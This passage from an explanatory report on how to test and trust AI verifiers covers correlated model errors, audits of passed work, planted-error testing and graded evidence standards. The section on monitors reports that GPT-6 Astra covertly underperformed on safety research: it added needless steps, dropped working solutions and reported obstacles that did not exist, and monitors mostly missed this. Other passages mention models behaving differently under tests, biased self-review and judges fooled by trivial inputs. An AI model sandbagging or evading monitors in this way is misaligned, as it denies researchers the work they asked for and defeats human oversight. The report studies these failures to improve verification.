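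Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, and the researchers discarded solutions that failed basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining solutions were fully correct, and majority votes among five solutions were correct 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five solutions came from a single model.

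However, the single-model groups were correct more often than the mixed ones (94% against 91%), presumably because strong models had more solutions left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. A company that replaces a strong model with a weaker one to gain diversity may therefore lose more than it gains.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Model-based verifiers also tend to be wrong about the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine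 models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The design effect, which discounts test items that resemble one another, also applies to judges, so nine judges count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of similar judges would count as more than 2.6 independent votes.

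Models from different companies do not necessarily make more independent errors than models from the same company. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Errors were correlated about as strongly across companies as among three Google models. Small open models were much less accurate, but their errors had little correlation with those of the large models.

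Some of this overlap may come from errors in the reference labels. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that two judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of the items. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled items, so they will appear to fail together about 6.5 times as often as independence predicts. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels for their ten less accurate judges, and the correlation hardly changed. That check is less reassuring for judges that are right 92% of the time, because a few wrong labels can account for a large share of their apparent errors.

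Two studies from 2025 suggest that stronger models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues (not the team behind HALLMARK) compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, as Song (2026) reports in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They also found that a model judging others favours those that resemble it.

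The programming experiments compare authors with other authors, and the judging experiments compare verifiers with other verifiers, so neither directly shows how often a verifier misses flaws made by the author it checks. A model may write a flaw and still recognise it when asked to review the code. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, used a logic solver to prove that 89 programs were vulnerable, then asked the model that had written each program to review it. The models flagged 70 of the 89, a miss rate of about 21%. The study compared writing with reviewing, so it does not show whether another model would have missed fewer.

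### Does a model miss more of its own errors?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest direct comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions and had the models verify their own answers, answers by related models, and answers by unrelated ones. Verification improved accuracy most when author and verifier came from different model families, and least when a model checked itself. Among the more accurate models, the miss rate was higher when a model checked itself or a related model, and slightly lower when it checked an unrelated one.

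The models in Lu and colleagues' study may have missed more of their own errors because a model has the same blind spots when it checks as when it writes. But those errors may also have been harder for any verifier to catch. When a strong model checks itself, the author is strong, while its results on unrelated models are averaged over authors of all abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that almost every verifier misses more errors when the author is strong. Some of the stronger models also check their work as they write. One family did so in 96% of its answers, which left little for a second check by the same model to find.

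A fairer test has two models each write some work and then review both sets. If one model is the better reviewer, it will catch more errors in both sets. If one author's errors are harder to spot, both reviewers will catch fewer of them. Only a blind spot shared between writing and reviewing would make each model do relatively badly on its own work.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and each then reviewed both sets without running the code. The reviewer had to return a final program, so the results measure finding and repairing errors together.

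| | Claude's 10 failed drafts | GPT-5.5's 33 failed drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired by Claude | 3 | 26 |
| Repaired by GPT-5.5 | 3 | 21 |

Claude repaired more of GPT-5.5's failures than GPT-5.5 did. This could be because GPT-5.5 misses the same errors when reviewing as when writing, or because Claude is the better programmer. The two models did equally well on Claude's own failures, but those ten drafts are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct programs, so review by another company's model lowered the share of Claude's programs that worked from 91.4% to 82.8%.

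Song tested the idea on planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then, in separate sessions, inserted five errors into each. A new session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found 85, which is fewer than the 96 expected if the reviewers had missed errors independently, but more than the 64 found by two Claude reviews combined.

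The pair of different models did better than two reviews by the same model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Song also warns that the records of Claude's reviews can't be checked against raw output, and that the headline comparison uses Claude's best run of three. Because the errors were planted, the experiment measures how much two reviewers overlap, not how often Claude misses its own accidental mistakes.

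Models may also be lenient towards work merely because it appears to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, a 2026 study of AI monitors, models rated the same patches to real software as more correct when the patches appeared to be their own than when they appeared to come from another model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, a 2025 study of older models, the models on average failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside.

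These results concern the conversation in which the review happens, so a company can easily address the problem by opening a new session and not naming the author. That may not be enough. Song found little difference between Claude's reviews in a new session and in the original one, although the reviewers in the two conditions also saw different information. A new session removes any bias towards work labelled as the model's own, but not a misunderstanding that comes from training.

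The direct evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence that authors fail together and that judges err together. It suggests that a model often catches many of its own mistakes, and that a different model sometimes catches more. No experiment here shows how much of that advantage comes from the second model being different and how much from it being better. A company can run the two-author, two-reviewer test on its own tasks, and if it counts detections separately from repairs, it will learn more about its own case than it could from these studies.

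### People also fail together

Defenders of model-based verifiers can point out that human reviewers are not independent either. Reviewers trained at the same engineering school may overlook the same errors, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers often made the same mistakes.

Ghanem accepts this but replies that what matters is whether the verifier shares mistakes with this particular author. A person and a language model learn in different ways from different material, so their mistakes should overlap less than those of two copies of a model. The evidence for this is indirect, and Ghanem thinks the independence of a given person from a given model should be measured.

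In Kohli, the same calculation that reduced nine models to about two independent votes gave human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the data set. People's errors were correlated, but less so than the models'. The comparison probably favors people, because the reference label was the majority view of human annotators, so a misreading that most people share would count as the right answer.

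Human reviewers can also lose their independence. If they read the author's explanation or another model's verdict before looking at the work, they may adopt the same assumption. As with automation bias, it helps if reviewers record their own findings first. Safety standards define organisational independence by reporting lines and budgets, so two separate organisations can meet the standard while licensing the same model, and may therefore miss the same errors.

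### What a mixture of models adds

Mixed groups usually contain more independent information than groups of similar models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six large ones, the number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group was not always more accurate. On the main data set it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three large models from different companies. On a second data set, where the large models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three large models.

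Which models a company combines matters more than how many. Nogueira and colleagues found that some pairs of models failed on the same tests much less often than others, and that changing the programming language or prompt made less difference than changing the model. Choosing models from different vendors is not a reliable way to avoid shared errors, because vendors train on much of the same public text and code. To choose a second verifier, a company can collect flaws that the first one missed and see how many each candidate catches. A candidate with a mediocre overall detection rate may be the best choice if it catches those flaws and its false alarms are tolerable.

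Monperrus proposes that several agents should have to agree before they approve a change. But a repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment, which he worked on, shows that agents from different companies can write the same mistake. If reviewing agents share mistakes to the same extent, requiring agreement will stop many individual oversights but let through a misunderstanding that all the agents share.

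### Checks that do not rely on a model's judgement

Memory-error testers and proof checkers do not work the way language models do, so they can catch flaws that every model overlooks. Ghanem prefers such checks wherever they exist, but they only catch flaws in the properties they cover. A memory checker does not test whether the right person can open a file. Even the proof that the operating-system kernel seL4 meets its specification depends on that specification and on assumptions about the compiler and hardware.

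A formal tool can miss a model's misunderstanding when the statement it checks contains the same misunderstanding. Gupta and Joshi describe a system in which a language model translates answers into formal statements and a proof checker then verifies them. Only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right, presumably because some translations were wrong.

Ordinary code can fail for the same reason. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. The software computed seven totals twice, once in Python from the source files and once by querying a database, and it would not finish unless the results matched. All seven matched, but three were wrong. The project reported that the catalogues disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit, but the right figure was about 220.

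Both computations used the same list of status codes, written by people who had misunderstood one of the catalogues. That catalogue records each phase of an object's flight, so a code such as "docked" means only that a phase has ended. The software treated an object as still in orbit unless its code was on a list of "gone" codes, so it counted a contradiction whenever a spacecraft had docked and later landed. Rovai's first correction, 261, was also wrong because it relied on a misreading of the codes for explosions and collisions.

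Rovai then tested whether language models would write a more independent check by giving three Claude models the faulty code and asking for a second way to compute the total, 75 times in all. In some requests, Rovai explicitly asked for independence or forbade the models to reuse code. Of the 75 programs, 72 gave the wrong figure of 932. Adding the catalogue's own definitions to the request hardly helped, as 29 of 30 programs still gave 932. One of the 75 programs would have exposed the problem, because it stopped and listed the codes nobody had classified.

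The 72 out of 75 comes from one project, one kind of error and one family of models, so it is not a general rate. The models had also seen the faulty code before they wrote their checks, and may have accepted its interpretation. Sion and April's verifier, by contrast, wrote its first tests from the specification alone. A company can do the same by withholding the author's code and reasoning until the verifier has committed to an interpretation. This will not catch mistakes in the specification itself, so someone who knows what the system is for has to read the definitions.

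## What can be learned from verifiers in use

A verifier in daily use checks real work by the company's actual author, under the conditions that tests try to imitate. After a year it may have judged more changes than any team could label. But most of what companies publish about their verifiers describes how people responded to the comments, which leaves out the flaws the verifiers missed, because a missed flaw produces no comment.

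### What companies count

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists the outcomes that industrial studies of AI code review treat as signs of usefulness. Some studies measure how often developers used an edit the tool suggested, or how often and how quickly they closed its comments. Others measure how often a human reviewer forwarded a comment to the author, or whether the code changed afterwards. Flaws that the tool missed do not lower any of these figures.

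The figures also vary widely. The same paper gives one for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites one for Beko, a household appliance maker. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) analysed developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a commercial code-review tool. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a one-week trial of a tool that looks for security flaws.

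| Tool | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCommenter at Google | Comments that developers resolved | near 40% |
| Automated reviewer at Beko | Comments with the status "resolved" | 73.8% |
| CodeRabbit | Comments that developers accepted | 36.4% |
| iCodeReviewer, first production line | Comments that developers accepted | 84% for C and C++, 71% for Java |

In all four cases the figure depends on what developers did with the comments they received. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 1% incorrect findings is similar, since the company's engineers marked the findings. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports a study at the telecoms company in which eight expert developers from outside the review read AI reviews of ten pieces of code and noted which parts were relevant. Their judgement is more independent, but it covers very little code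 and still concerns only what the reviews contained.

An acceptance rate does not even measure false alarms well. Developers rejected 56.3% of CodeRabbit's comments, partly because suggestions were invalid or didn't fit the project's coding practices. Acceptance also depends on the team. The tool that iCodeReviewer replaced had acceptance rates of about 49% and 39% in the first production line, calculated from the reported gains. The rate also rose in a second production line, by about 37%, but remained low.

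*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites classic studies in which about 75% of code review comments concerned maintainability, such as naming and structure, rather than errors. If an AI reviewer's comments have a similar mix, a high acceptance rate may mostly reflect good advice about maintainability. The paper treats GitHub's figure of 60 million reviews by its Copilot assistant as a vendor-reported sign of scale, which seems right.

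A review comment can also count as "resolved" when the fault it reported has not been fully or permanently fixed. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity below one. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. Someone reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated but leaves the fault in place. Someone then adds a rule against negative numbers, which still lets zero through. A later change fixes the function completely, and another breaks it again.

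Alenezi tested how often such histories mislead by constructing revision histories of small Python programs, with 441 review concerns and checks that showed whether each fault was gone. One simple rule treated a concern as resolved once the commented lines had changed. When the fault was still present, this rule wrongly marked the concern as resolved 72.9% of the time. The histories are artificial, so this figure does not estimate how often companies make the mistake, but it does show that a resolution rate can be high while the faults remain.

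### Counting the flaws that passed

A company can learn what its verifier misses only by checking work the verifier passed. In the earlier example, experts examined all 125 flagged changes and found 80 flawed, then examined a random 100 of the 875 passed changes and found two flawed.

The estimated detection rate is still about 82%, because each flaw found in the audit represents 8.75 flaws among the passes. Dividing the 80 detected flaws by the 82 the company now knows of would give 98%, which is too high because it counts each audit flaw only once.

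Medical statisticians call this error partial-verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. The bias also distorts the false-alarm rate. The verifier had flagged 45 (31%) of the 143 sound changes the experts examined, but after the same correction the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

The correction removes the bias, but the uncertainty shrinks only as the experts audit more. Suppose the company keeps using the verifier until it has judged 10,000 changes in the same proportions, and audits more of the passes.

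| Passes audited | Flawed passes found | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 82% | 56% to 97% |
| 400 | 8 | 82% | 70% to 91% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 82% | 75% to 88% |

Halving the interval's width requires about four times as many audits. At half an hour each, 1,000 audits take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one engineer's working year. That is a lot of work for a team of five, but a company that has stopped reviewing thousands of changes by hand can easily spare the time.

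The company can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by auditing risky work more heavily. Suppose 1,750 of the 8,750 passes are risky changes that affect payments or access rights, and the other 7,000 are routine. Experts audit 200 of each and find 16 flawed risky changes and one flawed routine change. The estimated number of missed flaws is 8% of 1,750 plus 0.5% of 7,000, or 140 + 35 = 175. That again gives a detection rate of 82%. If these flaw rates are right, the estimate is about as precise as one from a random audit of 640 passes.

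The estimate depends on weighting the two groups. Pooling them without weights gives 17 flaws in 400 audits, which implies 372 missed flaws and a detection rate of only 68%. The company also can't skip auditing the routine group, because one flaw in 200 audits is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.8%, which would mean some 190 missed flaws in changes that nobody considers risky.

OpenAI uses a similar approach to find problems in ChatGPT's behaviour. Its AI judges examine conversations in which the user's mood worsened, which OpenAI reports on its alignment blog are roughly twice as likely to contain problems. This is an efficient way to find problems, but the comparison also requires examining conversations in which the mood did not change, and it counts only the problems that AI judges can recognise.

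Auditors miss flaws too. Briand and colleagues reported that inspections catch 57% of flaws on average. If the company's auditors do the same, finding two flaws in 100 passed changes means about 3.5 are present, and the verifier's detection rate would be about 72%, not 82%. Auditors may also read a change less carefully if they know it has passed, so the company should mix passed and flagged changes and hide the verdicts.

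### Flaws that surface later

Some flaws that a verifier misses are found without an audit. A customer reports a fault, and an engineer traces it to a change and finds in the records that the verifier passed it. Engineers call such flaws escaped defects. Tracking them takes little extra work, because someone has to fix the fault anyway. Each one is a confirmed miss, so the count sets a minimum for the number of misses and a maximum for the detection rate.

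The true detection rate can be far below that maximum, especially at first. Suppose the verifier caught 800 flaws in 10,000 changes and missed 175, a detection rate of 82%. If 18 of the missed flaws surface within a month and 70 within a year, the rate appears to be 98% after a month and 92% after a year. The newest version of a verifier tends to look best because its misses have had the least time to surface. To compare two versions, a company should count only the defects that surfaced within the same number of days after each change.

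Many escaped defects are never counted. Engineers may blame an occasional wrong total on bad input, a security hole may go unnoticed until someone attacks it, and a programmer may replace faulty code without learning that it was faulty. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of code reviews failed to identify bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. That figure can include only bugs that somebody eventually found. Nobody can convert it into a miss rate without also knowing how many bugs the reviewers caught.

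Faults are also hard to trace to the changes that caused them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project in the seven days after an AI-written change than after their other changes. That looks like evidence that reviewers were letting flawed AI code through.

As a placebo check, the researchers then counted new features, which flawed code should not cause. Code authors also submitted features 4.8 points more often after AI-written changes. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so these code authors were probably busier. The researchers did not know which files each change had touched, and they describe the result as only suggestive. A company with this information can link fixes to changes more accurately, but it should still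 run a placebo check.

An audit can show how incomplete the count of escaped defects is. In the example above, an audit of 1,000 passes found 20 flaws, so the 7,750 unaudited passes should contain about 155. If 40 of these surface within six months, that is about a quarter of the missed flaws, though the uncertainty in the audit means the share could be anywhere from about 17% to 42%. The company can then multiply its six-month count of escaped defects by about four to estimate the total, until the kind of work or the number of users changes.

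Escaped defects can also help improve the verifier. Sion and April propose turning production incidents into new requirements in the document that states what a program must demonstrate before release. But once the company has adapted a verifier to an incident, catching that flaw again no longer shows how well the verifier detects new ones.

### Monitors that raised no alarm

AI companies also run verifiers, called monitors, on the behaviour of their own models. Monitors read a model's actions and often its written reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI published a case in which its monitors mostly missed a problem that its staff had noticed.

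OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra covertly did poor work on some safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to OpenAI's post as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI first noticed the problem on August 20 after staff complained. One researcher's project had stalled for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model.

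OpenAI then tested the model on pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one task look like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capability description.

The gap was 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra openly refused, and still 4.7 points after it also removed the runs in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. A monitor that caught every such decision would therefore have missed most of the effect, which is why the monitors had so little to find.

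The same limit applies to OpenAI's figures from daily use. In 0.25% of employees' safety requests and 0.11% of their capability requests, Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user. OpenAI says 0.25% might be a lower bound, because the count leaves out cases where the model did not write the decision down.

OpenAI had not claimed that its monitors would catch this. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that the company's safety document for Astra said it "would likely be unable to catch" covert underperformance. The case shows that a model can misbehave without triggering its monitors. The discovery came from people who knew what good work on the task looked like, and from an experiment with a comparison group.

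One of the verifiers used in training may also have favoured covertly reduced help. IT之家 reports that in certain tests an automatic grader rated such help above both open refusal and complete work. OpenAI could not establish whether this grader caused the behaviour.

A company that uses a monitor would not necessarily rely on it alone. According to Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

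Lindsey also gives a reason to expect that monitors that read a model's output will get worse even if the monitors don't change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A monitor that reads this reasoning could therefore miss more with each new model. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Technical primer* (2026) that the "efficacy and limits" of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood".

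### Planting errors in live work

A company can test a verifier in use by adding changes with known flaws to the stream of real ones, much as airport X-ray machines can insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag to test whether the screener notices it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), a study of AI reviews of AI-written code, proposes a benchmark built from known defects in realistic changes. Its own data came from GitHub reviews, which record what the reviewers did but not whether they were right.

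The main advantage of planting errors in live work is that it quickly reveals a drop in the verifier's detection rate. Suppose the verifier normally catches 80% of planted errors, the company plants 20 a week, and it investigates whenever the verifier catches 12 or fewer. If an update lowers the detection rate to 50%, the company has about an 87% chance of noticing in the first week. An unchanged verifier would set off a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. An audit of passes would need far more labour to detect the same drop as quickly.

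A planted flaw could reach customers. To prevent this, the company can plant the flaw in a copy of a real change, send the copy through the same queue as real changes, and have the release system refuse to merge it whatever the verifier's verdict. It also has to keep the copy away from coding agents, which might build on the faulty code. If people review the same queue, the planted flaws take up their time, and they may start to dismiss strange findings as tests.

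The verifier may also recognise a planted error as a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluation is looking for. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. Planted errors in live work are probably useful for comparing verifiers too, but converting their detection rate into a rate for the author's own errors requires auditing work the verifier passed.

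The company must also avoid using the planted errors to improve the verifier. If engineers rewrite the verifier's instructions every time it misses a planted error, the share of planted errors it catches will rise even if it has only learned what they look like.

### When a record of use supports a claim

Even if nobody audits the work that a verifier passes, a record of its use can show that it finds real flaws, that its flags are worth reading and that it saves time. That may be most of what a company needs to know about a tool like NVIDIA's requirements reviewer, which adds a check without replacing any. But even a long record of this kind is not enough for a company that wants to stop reviewing the work its verifier passes.

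Like any test, an audited record supports a claim about the detection rate only for the version and kind of work it covers. Suppose a company audits 100 passes a month for a calendar year and finds 24 flawed ones among 1,200. If the vendor replaced the model at the start of October, only 300 of those audits concern the current version. If six of the 300 were flawed, the estimated detection rate is still 82%, but the interval runs from about 68% to 93%. Adding the nine earlier months would narrow the interval only by assuming that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is what the company needs to find out.

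OpenAI similarly warns that findings from its internal monitoring may not apply outside the tasks its researchers do. It adds that rare failures may take long observation to detect, and that evidence that was enough to trust one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

A verifier's record can also become misleading when the people around it change how they work. Some of the evidence of what the verifier missed comes from human reviewers who read the same code, and they seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46% for other changes, while the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code.

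Fewer comments could partly mean that the code has improved. But if a company's engineers are reading less of the code, they will also report fewer of the verifier's misses, and the verifier will appear to be improving. Before treating a fall in complaints as good news, the company should check how many of the changes the verifier passed have also been read by a person.

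## A standard of evidence graded by reliance

Planted errors, labelled samples and audits all take labour, and few uses of a verifier need all three. A tool that suggests comments to a reviewer needs much less evidence than one that approves work on its own. Several published proposals, from fields including drug regulation and structural engineering, try to match the evidence required for an AI system to its use. Together they provide most of a graded standard for verifiers.

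### What decides how much evidence is enough

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the risk, and the rating determines how strict the tests should be. Risk depends on *model influence* (how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how serious a wrong decision would be).

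In one of the agency's examples, a model decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which need 24 hours of monitoring in hospital. The drug can cause a life-threatening reaction and nothing else informs the decision, so influence, consequence and risk are all high. In the other, an AI camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so the agency rates the influence low and the risk medium.

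The vial example needs a qualification when the model is a verifier. Measuring a sample of vials will reveal that a camera system passes many bad ones, but will rarely find a single bad vial that the system missed. A later check protects against a particular miss only if it examines that item. Auditing a sample limits how long a high miss rate can go unnoticed, but the verifier is still the only check on most of the work.

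Ghanem grades actions by consequence and four other criteria. Reversibility, which Ghanem considers the most important of the five, is whether and how quickly someone can undo the action. Time-criticality is whether the decision must be made faster than a competent person could review it. Verifiability is whether there is a check independent of the model taking the action. A second model counts as such a check only if its coincident-failure ratio with the first is acceptably close to 1. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence what the model sees.

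The five criteria set a maximum level of autonomy. Generated code with no bearing on security may be merged without a person approving each change if it passes fixed tests, a sufficiently independent model reviews it, and the company can reverse the change. A person has to approve each change to login or encryption code, and should form a view of the change before reading the reasons given by the model that wrote it. People always decide on changes to the specification.

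Tan divides engineering work into units, each with a rule for accepting the result, a list of evidence duties and a fallback. Each duty is labelled with the kind of evidence behind it, such as a proof, data or a recorded decision by someone with authority. If any duty is unmet, the unit is "not ready" and people do the work as they did before. Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence did not adequately show that the calculation was fine-grained enough, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement and did not count as passed.

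### What a company has to measure

Gupta and Joshi give the most specific list in the reporting protocol they recommend for studies that train language models against verifiers. It includes the two error rates on the author model's own output, an interval for each rate, the verifier's version and configuration, and the share of replies that contain no usable verdict. Researchers should also probe model-based verifiers with inputs designed to fool them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, language model judges could be made to approve a response that was only a colon.

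The FDA also wants uncertainty intervals on all performance estimates, test data that the developers did not use to build the model, and a summary of how well the reference method performs. If a person acts on the model's output, the company should test the person and the model together. None of this evidence shows whether the new process is better than the old one.

For that comparison, Tan requires the old process's error rate to come from the same items that the model accepts. Suppose reviewers let flaws through in 3% of all changes but only 1% of simple ones, and a model accepts only simple changes. If 2% of the changes it accepts are flawed, the model seems to beat the reviewers, but its error rate on simple changes is twice theirs. Tan counts as model errors any accepted items that meet the written criterion but not the real requirement. The comparison also assumes that people handle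 rejected items as well as they would have without the model, which may not hold if the model's draft influences them.

Konrad and colleagues' "Verification Coverage" records whether six arrangements are in place around a model: a defined area of use, a way to check outputs, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a route for affected people to appeal, and triggers for withdrawing permission. A model that lacks any required component does not get permission, so an excellent test result cannot make up for the lack of a plan to stop using the model. But a yes or no shows little about the quality of each component. For example, a company that audits ten changes a year could claim that it has monitoring.

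### What the proposals leave to judgement

None of the five sources gives a general pass mark. Gupta and Joshi don't need one because they want results that other researchers can compare. The FDA says that criteria should be stricter for high-risk models but gives no figures. Ghanem lets the person accountable for the system define "high" and "low" and set the acceptable coincident-failure ratio. Tan has the team choose a maximum error rate, a minimum share of items the model must decide, and a confidence level. Konrad and colleagues leave the final decision to named institutions, which may still refuse a model that has all six components.

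This is reasonable, because the right figure depends on how serious each of the two possible mistakes is. The danger is that a team picks its figures after seeing the results. Sion and April propose a remedy for software written by AI agents, the Verification Contract. It lists what someone must demonstrate for each requirement, and a person approves it before any code exists. A company can do the same for a verifier by writing down the pass mark before the test.

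The FDA's draft guidance is also "still pending finalization," according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. Its recommendations would not bind companies even in final form. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have left, which makes the pace of its AI plans uncertain, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.

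The agency has been stricter about drug manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes the acting head of its drug centre, who said that an expert in the manufacturer's quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent before the company acts on it. The agency has not said whether that review may shrink as evidence of a tool's reliability grows, a question the article raises.

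### Four levels of reliance

The FDA's idea of model influence can be turned into a scale for verifiers. At the lowest level, the verifier gives *advice*, and a person reviews all the work and may ignore the advice. At the second, it acts as a *filter* and decides which items people look at. At the third, it replaces *one of several checks*, and at the fourth, it is the *sole check*. Each level needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the levels below it. In the table, "inferred" marks a requirement that is not in any of the proposals but follows from the evidence on how verifiers fail.

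| Evidence | Needed from | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right, and the false-alarm rate | Advice | Inferred |
| Test of whether people still find what the verifier misses | Advice | FDA, which wants person and model tested together |
| Detection and false-alarm rates with intervals, for each class of error | Filter | Gupta and Joshi and FDA for the intervals; reporting by class inferred from Ghanem's ratio |
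| The same rates on the real author's errors | Filter | Gupta and Joshi, for training; inferred for other uses |
| Audits of passed work | Filter | Ghanem, for automated actions; inferred for filters |
| Triggers for a new test | Filter | Ghanem, Tan and FDA |
| Joint failure with the author | One of several checks | Ghanem |
| Joint failure with the remaining checks | One of several checks | Inferred |
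| Comparison with the check it replaces | One of several checks | Optional in Tan; inferred as a requirement |
| A fallback, and someone with the power to withdraw permission | One of several checks | Tan; Konrad and colleagues |
| Upper limit on the share of passed work that is flawed | Sole check | Tan |
| Limits on the harm a miss can do | Sole check | Ghanem |

A filter that chooses which documents people review belongs near the bottom of the evidence scale only if people could never have read everything. Suppose reviewers have time for 100 of 1,000 documents, and 50 of the 1,000 are flawed. A random choice would include about five flawed ones. A filter that puts 20 flawed documents among the 100 misses 30, but it gives the reviewers about four times as many to find. If the reviewers used to read all 1,000, the filter is now the only check on the 900 they no longer read, and the company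 needs the evidence required for a sole check.

A verifier that replaces one of several checks has to catch what the others miss, so its overall detection rate can mislead.

Sampling alone can't justify using a checker as the sole check where a single miss would be catastrophic, because a company would need thousands of labelled flaws to show a very low miss rate. A checker is therefore suitable as the sole check mainly for work that the company can quickly undo, or for verdicts that come with a proof. Konrad and colleagues similarly would not permit autonomous use in fields where nobody has a good way to check outputs, but they would let the model support a named person who makes the decision.

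The scale doesn't replace judging how serious an error would be. A filter for pacemaker requirements needs narrower intervals and more audits than a sole check on the wording of internal web pages.

### A worked case: replacing the second approval

Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve every code change. AI agents write most of the changes, and the company merges 200 routine changes a week. It wants a model to take over the second approval for those routine changes, while one engineer still reviews every change. The model would replace one of several checks. The figures that follow are invented to show the method.

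The claim is that, on routine changes the first reviewer has approved, this version of the model with these instructions catches more flaws than the second reviewer and flags no more than 10% of sound changes. A change is routine if it touches no code for logins, payments, access rights or stored data and the company can undo it within minutes. The company uses fixed rules to decide which changes are routine. If it used a model, it would need evidence for that model too.

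The test compares the model with the second reviewer on the flaws that the first reviewer missed. The second reviewer's detection rate on all flaws is irrelevant, because the first reviewer has already removed many of them. The test items come from the real author, so the result also reflects any tendency of the model to miss the same flaws as the author and the first reviewer.

For ten weeks, the second reviewers work as usual and the model reviews the same 2,000 changes. The reviewers record their verdicts before seeing the model's. Experts then examine every change that either of them flagged, without knowing who flagged it. For the comparison, the experts can skip changes that both passed, since a flaw that both missed counts equally against both.

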